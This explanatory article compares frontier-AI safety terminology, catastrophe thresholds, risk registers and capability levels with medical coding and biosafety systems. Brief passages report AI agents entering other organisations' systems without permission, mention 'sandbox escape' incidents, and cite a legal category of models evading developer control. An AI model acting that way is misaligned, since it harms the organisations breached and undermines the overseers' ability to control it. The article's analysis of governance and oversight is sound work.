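# Whether frontier AI has agreed safety standards and a shared risk register, as medicine and biology do

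## What frontier AI, safety standards, indicators and risk registers are

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI of its day, including the leading models and the agents that developers build on them. A general-purpose model can write, program, interpret images and reason across many subjects, whereas earlier AI systems did one job, such as recognising faces. An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to work through a long task with little supervision. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) gave an early official definition of a frontier model as one that can do a wide variety of tasks and at least matches the most advanced models then in existence. Later definitions do not all cover the same systems.

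Medicine and biology use shared systems to manage risks. Doctors report drug side effects in standard coded terms, laboratories work at one of four containment levels, and governments keep lists of dangerous pathogens. Some of the underlying standards have legal force. The question of whether frontier AI has anything equivalent became pressing in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. Each developer still judges its own models against its own thresholds, so two companies that both report a model as "below the threshold" may mean different things.

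### Developers and institutions

A few companies build frontier models. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and the best known in China include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Several of them publish a frontier safety framework, a company's own policy on severe risks that describes the tests it will run and the safeguards it promises.

The organisations that oversee or work with frontier AI developers have very different powers. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States, test models for dangerous abilities, but neither is a regulator. The European Commission's AI Office is a regulator, and it supervises providers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. The Frontier Model Forum, the main industry forum, lets developers compare practices and publish joint technical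 guidance.

Standards organisations write specifications that anyone may adopt. The two most relevant here are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both federations of national standards bodies. Both use a fixed procedure to approve documents. According to ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, a document of its type needs approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, also appears often in this field, and much of what it publishes on risk is voluntary guidance.

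### Hazard, harm and risk

ISO/IEC Guide 51 tells people who draft standards how to write about safety. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability includes exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm.

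If a model can find and exploit flaws in hospital software, that ability is a hazard. Exposure depends on who can use the model and how many hospitals run the flawed program. The hazardous event is an attack, and a hospital with good offline backups can limit the damage. Severity is how badly patients are injured when their treatment stops. If the software's maker repairs the flaw, the risk falls even though the model has not changed.

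The example also shows why capability, which is what a model can do, differs from risk, which also depends on the rest of the chain. Civil aviation in the United States limits risk itself. The probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In their review of the field, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found that frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer says that stronger safeguards are required. Ziosi and colleagues object that such thresholds capture the possibility of harm but often leave out outside factors, such as who the likely attackers are. Capability thresholds are still practical, because a developer can test what a model can do before release but can at best estimate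 the probability that a stranger will misuse it.

"Risk" has a second official meaning. BSI's *Risk management* (2022), the British edition of the international vocabulary standard ISO 31073, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be good or bad. The objectives are those of the organisation managing the risk. A developer can therefore list "a competitor releases first" as a risk in this sense, but not in the Guide 51 sense, because nobody is injured. The Guide 51 meaning is more useful for dangers to the public, and Ziosi and colleagues give it priority in their review for that reason. However, harm to health, property and the environment does not obviously include discrimination or the loss of a legal right, and both come up often in debates about AI.

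ISO/IEC define "safety" as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and warn that the public tends to understand "safe" as "protected from all hazards". They recommend that standards avoid using "safe" and "safety" as adjectives where possible, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". In 2023 the UK government defined AI safety as the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI. This definition describes an activity that a company can carry on indefinitely, whereas the ISO/IEC definition describes a condition that a product can be judged against only after someone has decided how much risk is tolerable.

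### Tolerance, thresholds and indicators

Who makes that decision depends on which document one reads. In Guide 51, tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context on the basis of society's current values. Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, a NIST guide, use the phrase "risk tolerance" for the readiness of an organisation or stakeholder to bear the risk that remains after it has taken its measures, in pursuit of its own objectives. (They take this wording from ISO's *Risk management* (2009), a vocabulary that ISO withdrew in November 2023, so even the shared dictionaries have editions to keep track of.)

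The two phrases give the choice to different people, though they sound interchangeable. The difference matters more as more of the potential losses fall on people outside the company. In 2023, the UK government acknowledged that frontier developers' thresholds often concern effects on the rest of society. It suggested that developers consult outsiders, including public authorities, when setting thresholds, but it did not propose to set them itself.

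A threshold is a line that triggers an action fixed in advance, such as tighter security or a halt to a release. To be useful to outsiders, it has to be specific. In one document, the UK government said that several observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has crossed the line. It doubted that testing science was good enough for predefined tests to catch every risk reliably, so it advised developers to also use wider evidence, such as expert forecasts, and to set lower "buffer" thresholds so that safeguards are in place before a model reaches the dangerous level.

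An indicator is a measurable quantity taken as a sign of how large a risk is. According to Quinn and colleagues, it should give early warning that a tolerance limit is getting close. In a hospital, the number of infections per thousand operations is an indicator. The infection rate that triggers an investigation is a threshold, and the judgement that some number of infections is acceptable, given what surgery achieves, is the hospital's risk tolerance. For an AI agent, the indicator might be the share of test runs in which it goes outside the area where it has permission to work. A low figure proves little unless separate evidence shows that it tracks the danger outside the test.

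### Taxonomies and risk registers

A taxonomy sorts risks into kinds, such as misuse, accident and loss of control. A risk register is a maintained record of particular risks, with an estimate, a response and a responsible person for each. People often offer a taxonomy when asked for a register, perhaps because both look like lists. A taxonomy would fill only the "risk category" column, one of a dozen in the register template that Quinn and colleagues provide.

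The other columns hold an identifier, a priority, a short description of what could happen, the likelihood, the impact, the combination of those two (which the guide calls exposure), the type, cost and description of the response, the owner, and the current status. The guide includes an invented example for an ordinary organisation, from which these entries come:

| Risk | Category | Likelihood | Impact | Exposure | Response |
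|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of a PC from reception | Physical protection | 0.75 | 0.1 | 7.5% (low) | Accept, $0 |
| Ransomware disables financial systems | System integrity | 0.9 | 0.9 | 80% (high) | Mitigate, $3.7 million |
| Natural disaster cuts communications | Contingency planning | 0.4 | 0.3 | 12% (low) | Transfer by insurance, $125,000 |
| Loss of a laptop holding designs | Communications protection | 0.8 | 0.7 | 56% (moderate) | Mitigate, $275,000 |
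| Personnel systems move to the cloud and save money | System acquisition | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% (moderate) | Exploit, $2 million |

Exposure is likelihood multiplied by impact, with some rounding. The last row is a gain, which belongs there because the guide uses the broad meaning of risk. A register built on Guide 51 would leave it out.

The arithmetic looks more exact than it is, because the likelihoods have no time period and an impact of 0.9 has no unit. Much of a register's value lies in its plainer columns. The ransomware entry, for example, names the person responsible for that risk and a deputy. ISO's *Management du risque* (2022), the French text of ISO 31073, defines a risk owner as someone with both responsibility for a risk and the authority to manage it. An organisation may also keep a fuller record for each entry, with the dates of the last and next assessments. Ziosi and colleagues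 propose that the register state its scope and assumptions, how its compilers identified the risks, and what has changed between versions, so that an auditor can trace how an entry came to be included.

A register also has to belong to somebody. One of the two glossary definitions in NIST's *Risk Register* describes a central record of current risks "for a given scope or organization". Large organisations combine registers from many departments, which Quinn and colleagues explain requires common phrasing, consistent categories, and a step that converts every entry into the same form before anyone ranks them. Head office can order its departments to do this. Rival companies or countries sharing a register would need the same conversion but would have no head office to order it, and someone would still have to own each risk.

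### Standards, guidelines and law

A safety standard is a written, agreed specification of what someone must do or achieve that others can use to check compliance. Under Guide 51, drafters should decide early who will assess the risk. For specific, known hazards, the drafting committee can assess the risk itself and write the result into the standard. Or it can leave the assessment to the manufacturer and prescribe only how to do it.

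For performance standards, a committee usually identifies the hazards and sets tests that a product must pass. A helmet standard, for example, can specify a drop test and the greatest shock that may reach the head. Management standards, such as ISO 14971 for medical devices, instead require the manufacturer to identify hazards, estimate the risks, reduce those it finds intolerable and keep records. A certificate for a management standard shows that the manufacturer followed this process, but the product can still be dangerous if the manufacturer missed a hazard or tolerated too much risk. Committees often cannot write performance standards for a new technology because its hazards are not yet well known. Ziosi and colleagues note that existing AI-specific risk standards mostly address systems built for one task and largely predate general-purpose models.

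Neither kind is law. The BSI text warns that compliance with a British Standard "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations". A company that ignores a standard breaks no law unless a statute, a regulator or a contract makes the standard binding. Guidelines are looser still. The UK government's 2023 document listed nine safety processes and stated that it was not mandating any combination of them. Some instruments, such as the EU Code of Practice, fall between voluntary guidance and law. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets binding duties under the EU AI Act.

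### Four senses of "agreed"

A claim that a field has agreed safety standards can mean any of four things. The weakest is that people use words the same way, so that "incident" means the same kind of event to everyone. The next is that they measure the same way, so that two competent testers who examine the same thing get comparable results. Ziosi and colleagues describe how AI developers report the risk a model adds, but may compare it with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. Two reports of "little added risk" can therefore use different baselines.

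Having the same limits means that everyone acts at the same number. A duty to comply means that an authority can demand the action and penalise those who don't take it. The four don't have to come in this order. For example, a law can require companies to take reasonable care before anyone has agreed how to measure it.

Doctors across the world use the same terms and measurements for blood pressure, but guidelines differ on what counts as hypertension. Systolic and diastolic pressure are the pressures in the arteries when the heart contracts and when it relaxes. Doctors measure both with a cuff, in millimetres of mercury, so a reading from Chicago makes sense in Paris. Since 2017, the main American heart associations have diagnosed hypertension from 130/80, while the European Society of Cardiology has kept the threshold at 140/90. A patient at 135/85 therefore has hypertension under the American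 guideline but only "elevated" pressure under the European one. Neither guideline has the force of law, so a doctor can leave a systolic pressure of 145 untreated if they judge that a frail patient would do badly on tablets. Cuff manufacturers, however, must satisfy a regulator before they can sell the device in the United States or the European Union.

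## Common terminology

Most side effects of medicines reach a regulator as descriptions rather than measurements. One doctor writes that a patient "felt queasy", another writes "sick to the stomach", and a third writes in Japanese. To find out whether a new drug causes more nausea than an old one, the regulator has to recognise all of these as the same complaint and know how bad each case was. Medicine uses a dictionary of codes for the complaint and a grading scale for its severity. Frontier AI has glossaries and legal definitions, but they differ on what a frontier model is and how many deaths count as a catastrophe.

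### Coding and grading a side effect

The dictionary is MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities. The International Council for Harmonisation, which brings together drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry, developed it in the 1990s, and its maintenance organisation issues a new version every March and September. Drug companies use it to report side effects to regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States. It has five levels, and nausea has a place on each:

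| Level | Number of terms | Where nausea sits |
|---|---|---|
| System organ class | 27 | Gastrointestinal disorders |
| High level group term | Over 330 | Gastrointestinal signs and symptoms |
| High level term | Over 1,700 | Nausea and vomiting symptoms |
| Preferred term | Over 25,000 | Nausea |
| Lowest level term | Over 80,000 | "Feeling queasy", "Nausea" and other wordings |

A coder looks for the lowest level term closest to the doctor's own words. These terms include synonyms and everyday phrases, and each belongs to exactly one preferred term, which stands for a single medical concept. Regulators usually count preferred terms. The higher levels group related concepts, so an analyst who suspects stomach trouble can retrieve reports of nausea and vomiting together. Some preferred terms sit under two organ classes (influenza is both an infection and a respiratory illness), but MedDRA's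 editors mark one class as primary so that nobody counts a report twice. Each term's eight-digit code is the same in every language edition.

MedDRA codes do not record severity. Cancer researchers grade that with the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE), a scale from the US National Cancer Institute whose terms come from MedDRA. It has five general grades and specific wording for each side effect. The nausea entries here paraphrase version 5.0, from 2017. (The institute issued a sixth version in 2025.)

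| Grade | General meaning | Nausea |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mild, no treatment needed | Less appetite, but eating habits unchanged |
| 2 | Moderate, with minor treatment or trouble with tasks such as shopping | Eats less, without significant weight loss, dehydration or malnutrition |
| 3 | Severe but not immediately life-threatening | Cannot take in enough food or fluid, and needs tube feeding, intravenous feeding or a hospital stay |
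| 4 | Life-threatening | No entry |
| 5 | Death | No entry |

Suppose a company tests a cancer drug in Lyon and Boston. The doctor in Lyon notes that her patient has bad *mal au cœur* and leaves half his meals. The phrase means nausea, but a careless translator might write "pain in the heart", and the report could be filed as a heart problem. The doctor in Boston writes that his patient is "a little queasy" and eats about half of what she used to. The French coder picks the French term for nausea, and the American coder picks "Feeling queasy". Both terms fall under the preferred term Nausea, code 10028813. The doctors describe the severity differently, but the grade depends on what the patients can eat and drink. Both eat less and neither has lost weight or become dehydrated, so both are at grade 2, and the company can count the two reports together.

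The code does not show that the drug caused the nausea. Outside trials, doctors seldom use the grades, and regulators instead ask whether a side effect was "serious", a legal category that includes death, a hospital stay and lasting disability. *Reliability of adverse symptom event reporting by clinicians* (Atkinson et al., 2012) compared the grades that two clinicians gave to the same cancer patients and found only moderate agreement on symptoms such as nausea. The study could measure this disagreement because both clinicians used the same scale. A similar study of AI incidents would first need a scale that both raters accept.

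### The international AI glossary

ISO/IEC 22989, published in July 2022, is the nearest thing AI has to a common dictionary. Ziosi and colleagues refer readers to it for AI terms and to ISO 31073 for risk terms. ISO/IEC 22989 defines an AI system as an engineered system that produces outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for objectives people set. It also defines machine learning, neural networks, bias, robustness and explainability. It defines "narrow AI" as AI that handles defined tasks and "general AI" as AI that handles a broad range of tasks to a satisfactory level, but it has no test for "satisfactory".

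The 2022 glossary has no entries for "frontier model", "capability threshold" or "catastrophic risk". It came out four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which explains many of the gaps. The committee responsible for the glossary later began work on an amendment for generative AI.

Some terms have also changed meaning since ISO/IEC 22989, which defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve its goals. A thermostat arguably fits that definition. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) instead defines agents as systems that plan tasks of several steps and use tools. This excludes the thermostat and is much closer to the systems that broke into other companies' networks in 2026. Researchers in Beijing and Cambridge led the report, with contributors from Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and the British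 Standards Institution, but it represents only its writing group's views and doesn't commit any of the contributors to using its terms.

### Frontier models by compute and by capability

Legislators have mostly defined the most advanced models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. For a typical language model, a good estimate is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

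N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two to run the model forwards and about four to work out how the parameter should change. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion parameters, so 6ND is about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

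Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and so counts as a model with systemic risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those from later fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 405B is above the European threshold but below the Californian one.

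The two figures also have different legal roles. California's is part of the definition, so a foundation model below it is not a frontier model. The European figure only creates a presumption, and the underlying test is whether the model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A provider can argue that its model lacks such capabilities even though it exceeds the compute figure, and the European Commission can designate a model trained with less compute.

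Compute is an attractive measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and two people with the same records should get the same answer. But developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less compute. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European figure. DeepSeek built R1 on this model and reported in January 2025 that R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests.

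A capability definition can include R1, but only after someone decides which tests matter and which models are in the lead. Capability definitions also differ. The UK government's 2023 definition requires a model to perform a wide variety of tasks. The World Internet Conference's definition has no compute threshold and includes models that lead in one specialised field, as well as agents and robots built on frontier models. Ziosi and colleagues describe frontier AI as general-purpose systems that can do a wide range of tasks. They do not require these systems to be among the best, so a small model on a laptop might qualify.

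Applied to two models as they stood at release, and to a specialised one, the definitions give these results:

| Definition | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | The best model that only designs proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumed yes | No, unless the Commission designates it | No |
| California | No | No | No |
| UK government, 2023 | Arguably | Arguably | No |
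| World Internet Conference | Arguably | Arguably | Yes |

Anyone who publishes a number of incidents per frontier model therefore has to state which definition they used.

### Catastrophic risk and severe harm

Under California's 2025 Act, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of the forms listed in the Act:

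- The model gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, an event counts as "severe harm" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

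Suppose a man with little training in chemistry makes a nerve agent using instructions from a frontier model that he could not have found elsewhere, then releases it in a railway station and kills 60 people. Under California's definition, a catastrophic risk has materialised, because more than 50 people died in a single incident and the model gave expert help with a chemical weapon. The attack does not count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition, because "thousands" means at least 30 times as many deaths. OpenAI would still have reason to treat it as a warning, since a model that helped to kill 60 people might help someone else to kill thousands. But the company could report a catastrophe to the state and truthfully tell journalists that no severe harm had occurred.

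Under California's Act, the cause of the deaths matters as well as the number. If the same 60 people died because a railway's AI model misread a signal, the death toll would be high enough, but the accident would match none of the listed forms. If the attacker's instructions were publicly available in a substantially similar form, the Act would exclude the risk from that information. And if a chatbot contributed to 60 separate deaths over a year, the deaths would not result from a single incident, as the Act requires.

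The financial limits are even further apart, at $1 billion and hundreds of billions of dollars, and they cover different kinds of loss. If a cyberattack closes a port for a month, the lost trade is economic damage, but it may not count as damage to property or loss of property.

California's threshold determines which risks the law requires large developers to address, while OpenAI's helps the company choose which abilities to track. OpenAI also has separate terms, "High" and "Critical", for the levels of those abilities. The different purposes justify different thresholds, but the mismatch still makes it hard to combine reports from several sources. The World Internet Conference sets no numerical threshold. It describes "catastrophic and existential risks" as widespread, hard to reverse and potentially a threat to humanity's long-term survival, so the railway station attack probably would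 not qualify. The attack would count as an "AI incident", a term that also covers one person's loss of property.

### "Super intelligence" and the renamed institutes

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The change applies to letters, websites, reports and policy documents, according to the full text in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Agencies do not have to alter earlier regulations, contracts or grants, and the wording of statutes stays the same. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that a week earlier Trump had told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" makes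 the technology "sound fake" and that he hoped other countries would adopt the new term.

The order gives "Super Intelligence" the federal legal definition of "artificial intelligence", which is a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. A spam filter fits this definition. But researchers already use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than people, and TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* points out this conflict.

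Both meanings of "superintelligence" are now in use in Washington. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. Under the order's definition, that ban would cover spam filters. Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to reserve the term for frontier language models that are close to superintelligence or have reached it. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition for federal law. Giella's article of 6 December, published eight days after that deadline, still gave the old definition.

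Within a day, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government", according to the text in the Hindustan Times' *California Governor Gavin Newsom keeps ‘artificial intelligence’ name unchanged*. A California developer may therefore have to use different terms with the state and federal governments.

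Federal agencies mix the terms "AI" and "super intelligence". Giella found that half of the 12 projects in a Department of Energy announcement about "Super Intelligence" had "AI" in their names or descriptions. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence*, which dates from 2017 and had been renamed by 30 September 2026, still lists the agency's "AI Risk Management Framework". NIST also used the new term in a draft on measurement, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which it opened for comment in November. "Uplift" is the extra ability that someone gains from using a model, and researchers elsewhere study it as "AI uplift".

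So far the new term is mostly an inconvenience, because anyone can replace "SI" with "AI" in a federal document without changing its meaning. A new definition from Congress would be more serious. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, a legal analysis, notes that many contract requirements and reporting duties depend on the current statutory definition, and warns that federal terms could diverge from state laws and international standards. If the new definition covered only very advanced systems, "SI" and "AI" would no longer be interchangeable, and the meaning of a federal document would depend on when it was written.

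The institutes that test models have changed their names too. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, the new name signalled a move away from "safety", but the institute's main role looked much the same. NIST's AI safety consortium, a group of about 280 organisations, also dropped "safety" from its name, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. By October 2026 the American centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, the name used in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

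The British and American institutes still test models for dangerous abilities, although a reader might conclude from their names that they have stopped working on safety. The distinction between "safety" and "security" is also hard to translate into Chinese. English speakers tend to use "security" for protection against attackers and "safety" for protection against accidents as well, but the Chinese word *anquan* covers both terms.

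### Whether words must come first

Supporters of a shared glossary argue that nobody can measure what they have not defined. The nausea example supports them, because without a common code for the reports from Lyon and Boston, the company could treat them as unrelated and miss a pattern spread across twenty different phrases. Similarly, if one AI company records an agent's break-in as a "sandbox escape", another calls it a "scope violation" and a third files it under "misconfigured evaluation", a regulator cannot tell whether such events are becoming more common. Delay also makes definitions harder to align, because each legislature that acts alone writes its own into law.

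The counterargument is that a committee cannot define things engineers have not yet built, and that a fast-moving field settles its terms through use. ISO/IEC 22989 was out of date within months on the systems that now matter most. "Frontier AI", by contrast, spread without a standards committee. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al.) used the term in July 2023, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum the same month. A version of the term was in California law by September 2025. In medicine, too, regulators collected side-effect reports for some 30 years in several competing vocabularies before MedDRA replaced most of them.

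The word "frontier" spread through use, but it has at least four meanings. People drop an ambiguous word when the confusion harms them, and a company loses little by keeping a definition that excludes its own model or accident. One government can also quickly undo a settled usage, as the "super intelligence" order shows. There is therefore a strong case for deliberately fixing the meanings of some words, at least those that determine what people count.

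MedDRA's design suggests that this need not mean freezing the whole vocabulary. Its lowest level includes the phrases doctors use, and its editors add new ones twice a year, while the preferred terms above change more slowly. In an AI equivalent, one company could keep "sandbox escape" and another "scope violation", with both linked to a shared term such as "agent accessed a system without permission". For severity, companies and governments could start by recording the number of deaths, the number of injuries and the cost of the damage separately from any label. Every record of the nerve agent attack would then list 60 deaths, whether or not the organisation filing it used the word "catastrophic".

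## Danger levels and the measurements behind them

Accidents are graded afterward by their deaths and costs, but biologists also grade danger beforehand, with one scale for microbes and another for the laboratories that handle them. Anthropic borrowed the idea for AI in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own levels. The companies' definitions of the levels for biological weapons are now fairly similar. Their tests for whether a model has reached a level differ much more, and scores on these tests only weakly predict what a beginner can do in a laboratory with the model's help.

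### Risk groups and biosafety levels

Biologists sort microbes into risk groups and laboratories into biosafety levels. The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes the best-known version of both scales, and the third edition of its *Laboratory biosafety manual* (2004) gives each scale four grades. The microbes in this table are common textbook examples.

| Grade | Microbes in this risk group | Example | Laboratory at this biosafety level |
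|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unlikely to cause disease in people or animals | Baker's yeast | Open bench and good basic technique |
| 2 | Can cause disease, but treatment exists and spread is limited | Most *Salmonella* | Adds protective clothing, a biohazard sign and a ventilated cabinet for work that may create aerosols |
| 3 | Usually cause serious disease but do not ordinarily spread between individuals; treatment exists | Tuberculosis bacterium | Adds special clothing, controlled access and inward airflow, with cabinets or similar devices for all work |
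| 4 | Usually cause serious disease and spread readily, usually with no effective treatment | Ebola virus | Adds an airlock, a shower on the way out, and sealed cabinets or positive-pressure suits |

(An aerosol is a cloud of droplets or particles small enough to breathe in.)

WHO advises each country to draw up its own list of microbes based on how severe the disease is, how the microbe spreads and in which hosts, and whether prevention and treatment are available locally. A microbe may not fit any one group's description. Tuberculosis spreads between people through the air, so it does not match the wording of group 3, but drugs usually cure it, so it does not match group 4 either. Local conditions also matter, including how many people are already immune, so two countries can correctly put the same microbe in different groups.

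The definitions also vary. In the US National Institutes of Health version, which the University of Illinois prints beside WHO's, group 1 covers agents not associated with disease in healthy adult humans. Under that definition, a microbe that harms only cattle could be in group 1, whereas WHO would put it in a higher group.

The biosafety level depends on both the microbe's risk group and what people do with the microbe. A group 2 microbe generally needs a level 2 laboratory. If an experiment sprays it into the air at high concentration, WHO advises that level 3 may be more appropriate, because level 3 contains aerosols better. Someone who knows the microbe, the equipment and the procedure has to make that judgement.

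Many laboratories matched the biosafety level to the risk group number anyway. In the foreword to its *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020), WHO acknowledges that its earlier classification had led people to think the two correspond directly. The new edition starts from a risk assessment instead. Staff estimate how likely an exposure or release is (unlikely, possible or likely) and how bad the consequences would be (negligible, moderate or severe). A possible exposure with moderate consequences is a medium risk, and a likely exposure with severe consequences is a very high one. The laboratory then chooses from three sets of precautions: core requirements (enough for most clinical work), heightened control measures and maximum containment.

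WHO illustrates this with a treatable microbe that spreads through the air and can infect people at a low dose. The microbe is the same in every row:

| Work | Initial risk | Precautions | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic test on sputum after killing the microbe | Very low | Core | Very low |
| Sputum smear under a microscope | Low | Core | Very low |
| Growing it on a solid medium to test antibiotics | Medium | Heightened, such as respirators | Low |
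| Growing less than 50 ml to study the strain | High | Heightened, such as a safety cabinet | Low to medium |
| Growing more than 10 litres for an aerosol study in animals | High | Heightened, such as a cabinet and respirators | Medium |

WHO (2021) used COVID-19 as an example when it announced the manual. People did rapid tests outside laboratories, while scientists who isolated the virus needed much stricter conditions. WHO made the change mainly so that poor countries could run more diagnostic laboratories, without having to build an expensive one for every microbe with a high number. The drawback is that an inspector can check a fixed list of equipment more easily than the quality of somebody's judgement. The American guidance on laboratory biosafety still uses the four levels.

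### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, its frontier safety framework, appeared in September 2023 and introduced "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs, modelled loosely on the American biosafety levels. ASL-1 was for systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave information that was too unreliable to use or no better than a search engine's. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that showed a low level of autonomy. Anthropic left the definition of ASL-4 for later.

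Anthropic's levels came with a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research organisation GovAI.

Anthropic at first used one number for both a model and its safeguards, whereas biology grades a microbe and its laboratory separately. It separated the two in October 2024. Its announcement, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, describes "capability thresholds" for models and "ASL Standards" for the safeguards that each threshold requires. All its models were then under the ASL-2 Standard. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first under ASL-3. Anthropic had not shown that the model could help a beginner make a weapon. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes the company's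 explanation that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible".

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. In version 3.4 (2026), the company bases its recommendations for the industry on strong arguments for safety "rather than AI Safety Levels". It still uses the old name in "ASL-3 protections", a package that includes filters on dangerous requests, access controls and security measures. Anthropic explains that it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough.

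WHO and Anthropic therefore both moved from fixed levels towards case-by-case assessment, which is more flexible but makes risks harder to compare. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. WHO also lets laboratories decide what risk is acceptable, but they must still meet the requirements of national law, and they have decades of accident records to learn from. Anthropic's policy is voluntary, and there are few past cases to check its arguments against.

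### One model in four schemes

Suppose a new model, with its safeguards switched off, can guide a science graduate with no laboratory experience through making and releasing a known pathogen that could kill many thousands of people.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for biology and chemistry. A model is "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. It is "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process itself using laboratory equipment, without human intervention. The model in the example is High, so OpenAI would need adequate safeguards before releasing it. If the model were Critical, OpenAI would also need them during development.

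Anthropic also has two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. A model meets CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, make and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. The model in the example meets it. According to *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial web version of part of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1 too. CB-2 concerns new weapons at least as destructive as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's leading specialists. Anthropic supposes there are a few hundred such specialists.

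Google DeepMind uses "Critical Capability Levels". In the September 2025 version of its framework, a model reaches the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. The model in the example very probably qualifies, though Google DeepMind would have to estimate the added harm as well as how much the model helps.

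The EU Code of Practice requires each company that signs it to define its own risk tiers, rather than providing a common set. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and at least one must be beyond what the model has reached. If tiers do not suit a risk, the company can justify using other criteria instead.

| Scheme | Where the model falls | What lies above |
|---|---|---|
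| OpenAI | High | Critical: new threats, or production without people |
| Anthropic | CB-1 | CB-2: a substitute for top specialists on new weapons |
| Google DeepMind | First Critical Capability Level, if the added harm is severe | No second level for these weapons |
| EU Code of Practice | Whichever tier the provider has defined | At least one tier the model has not reached |

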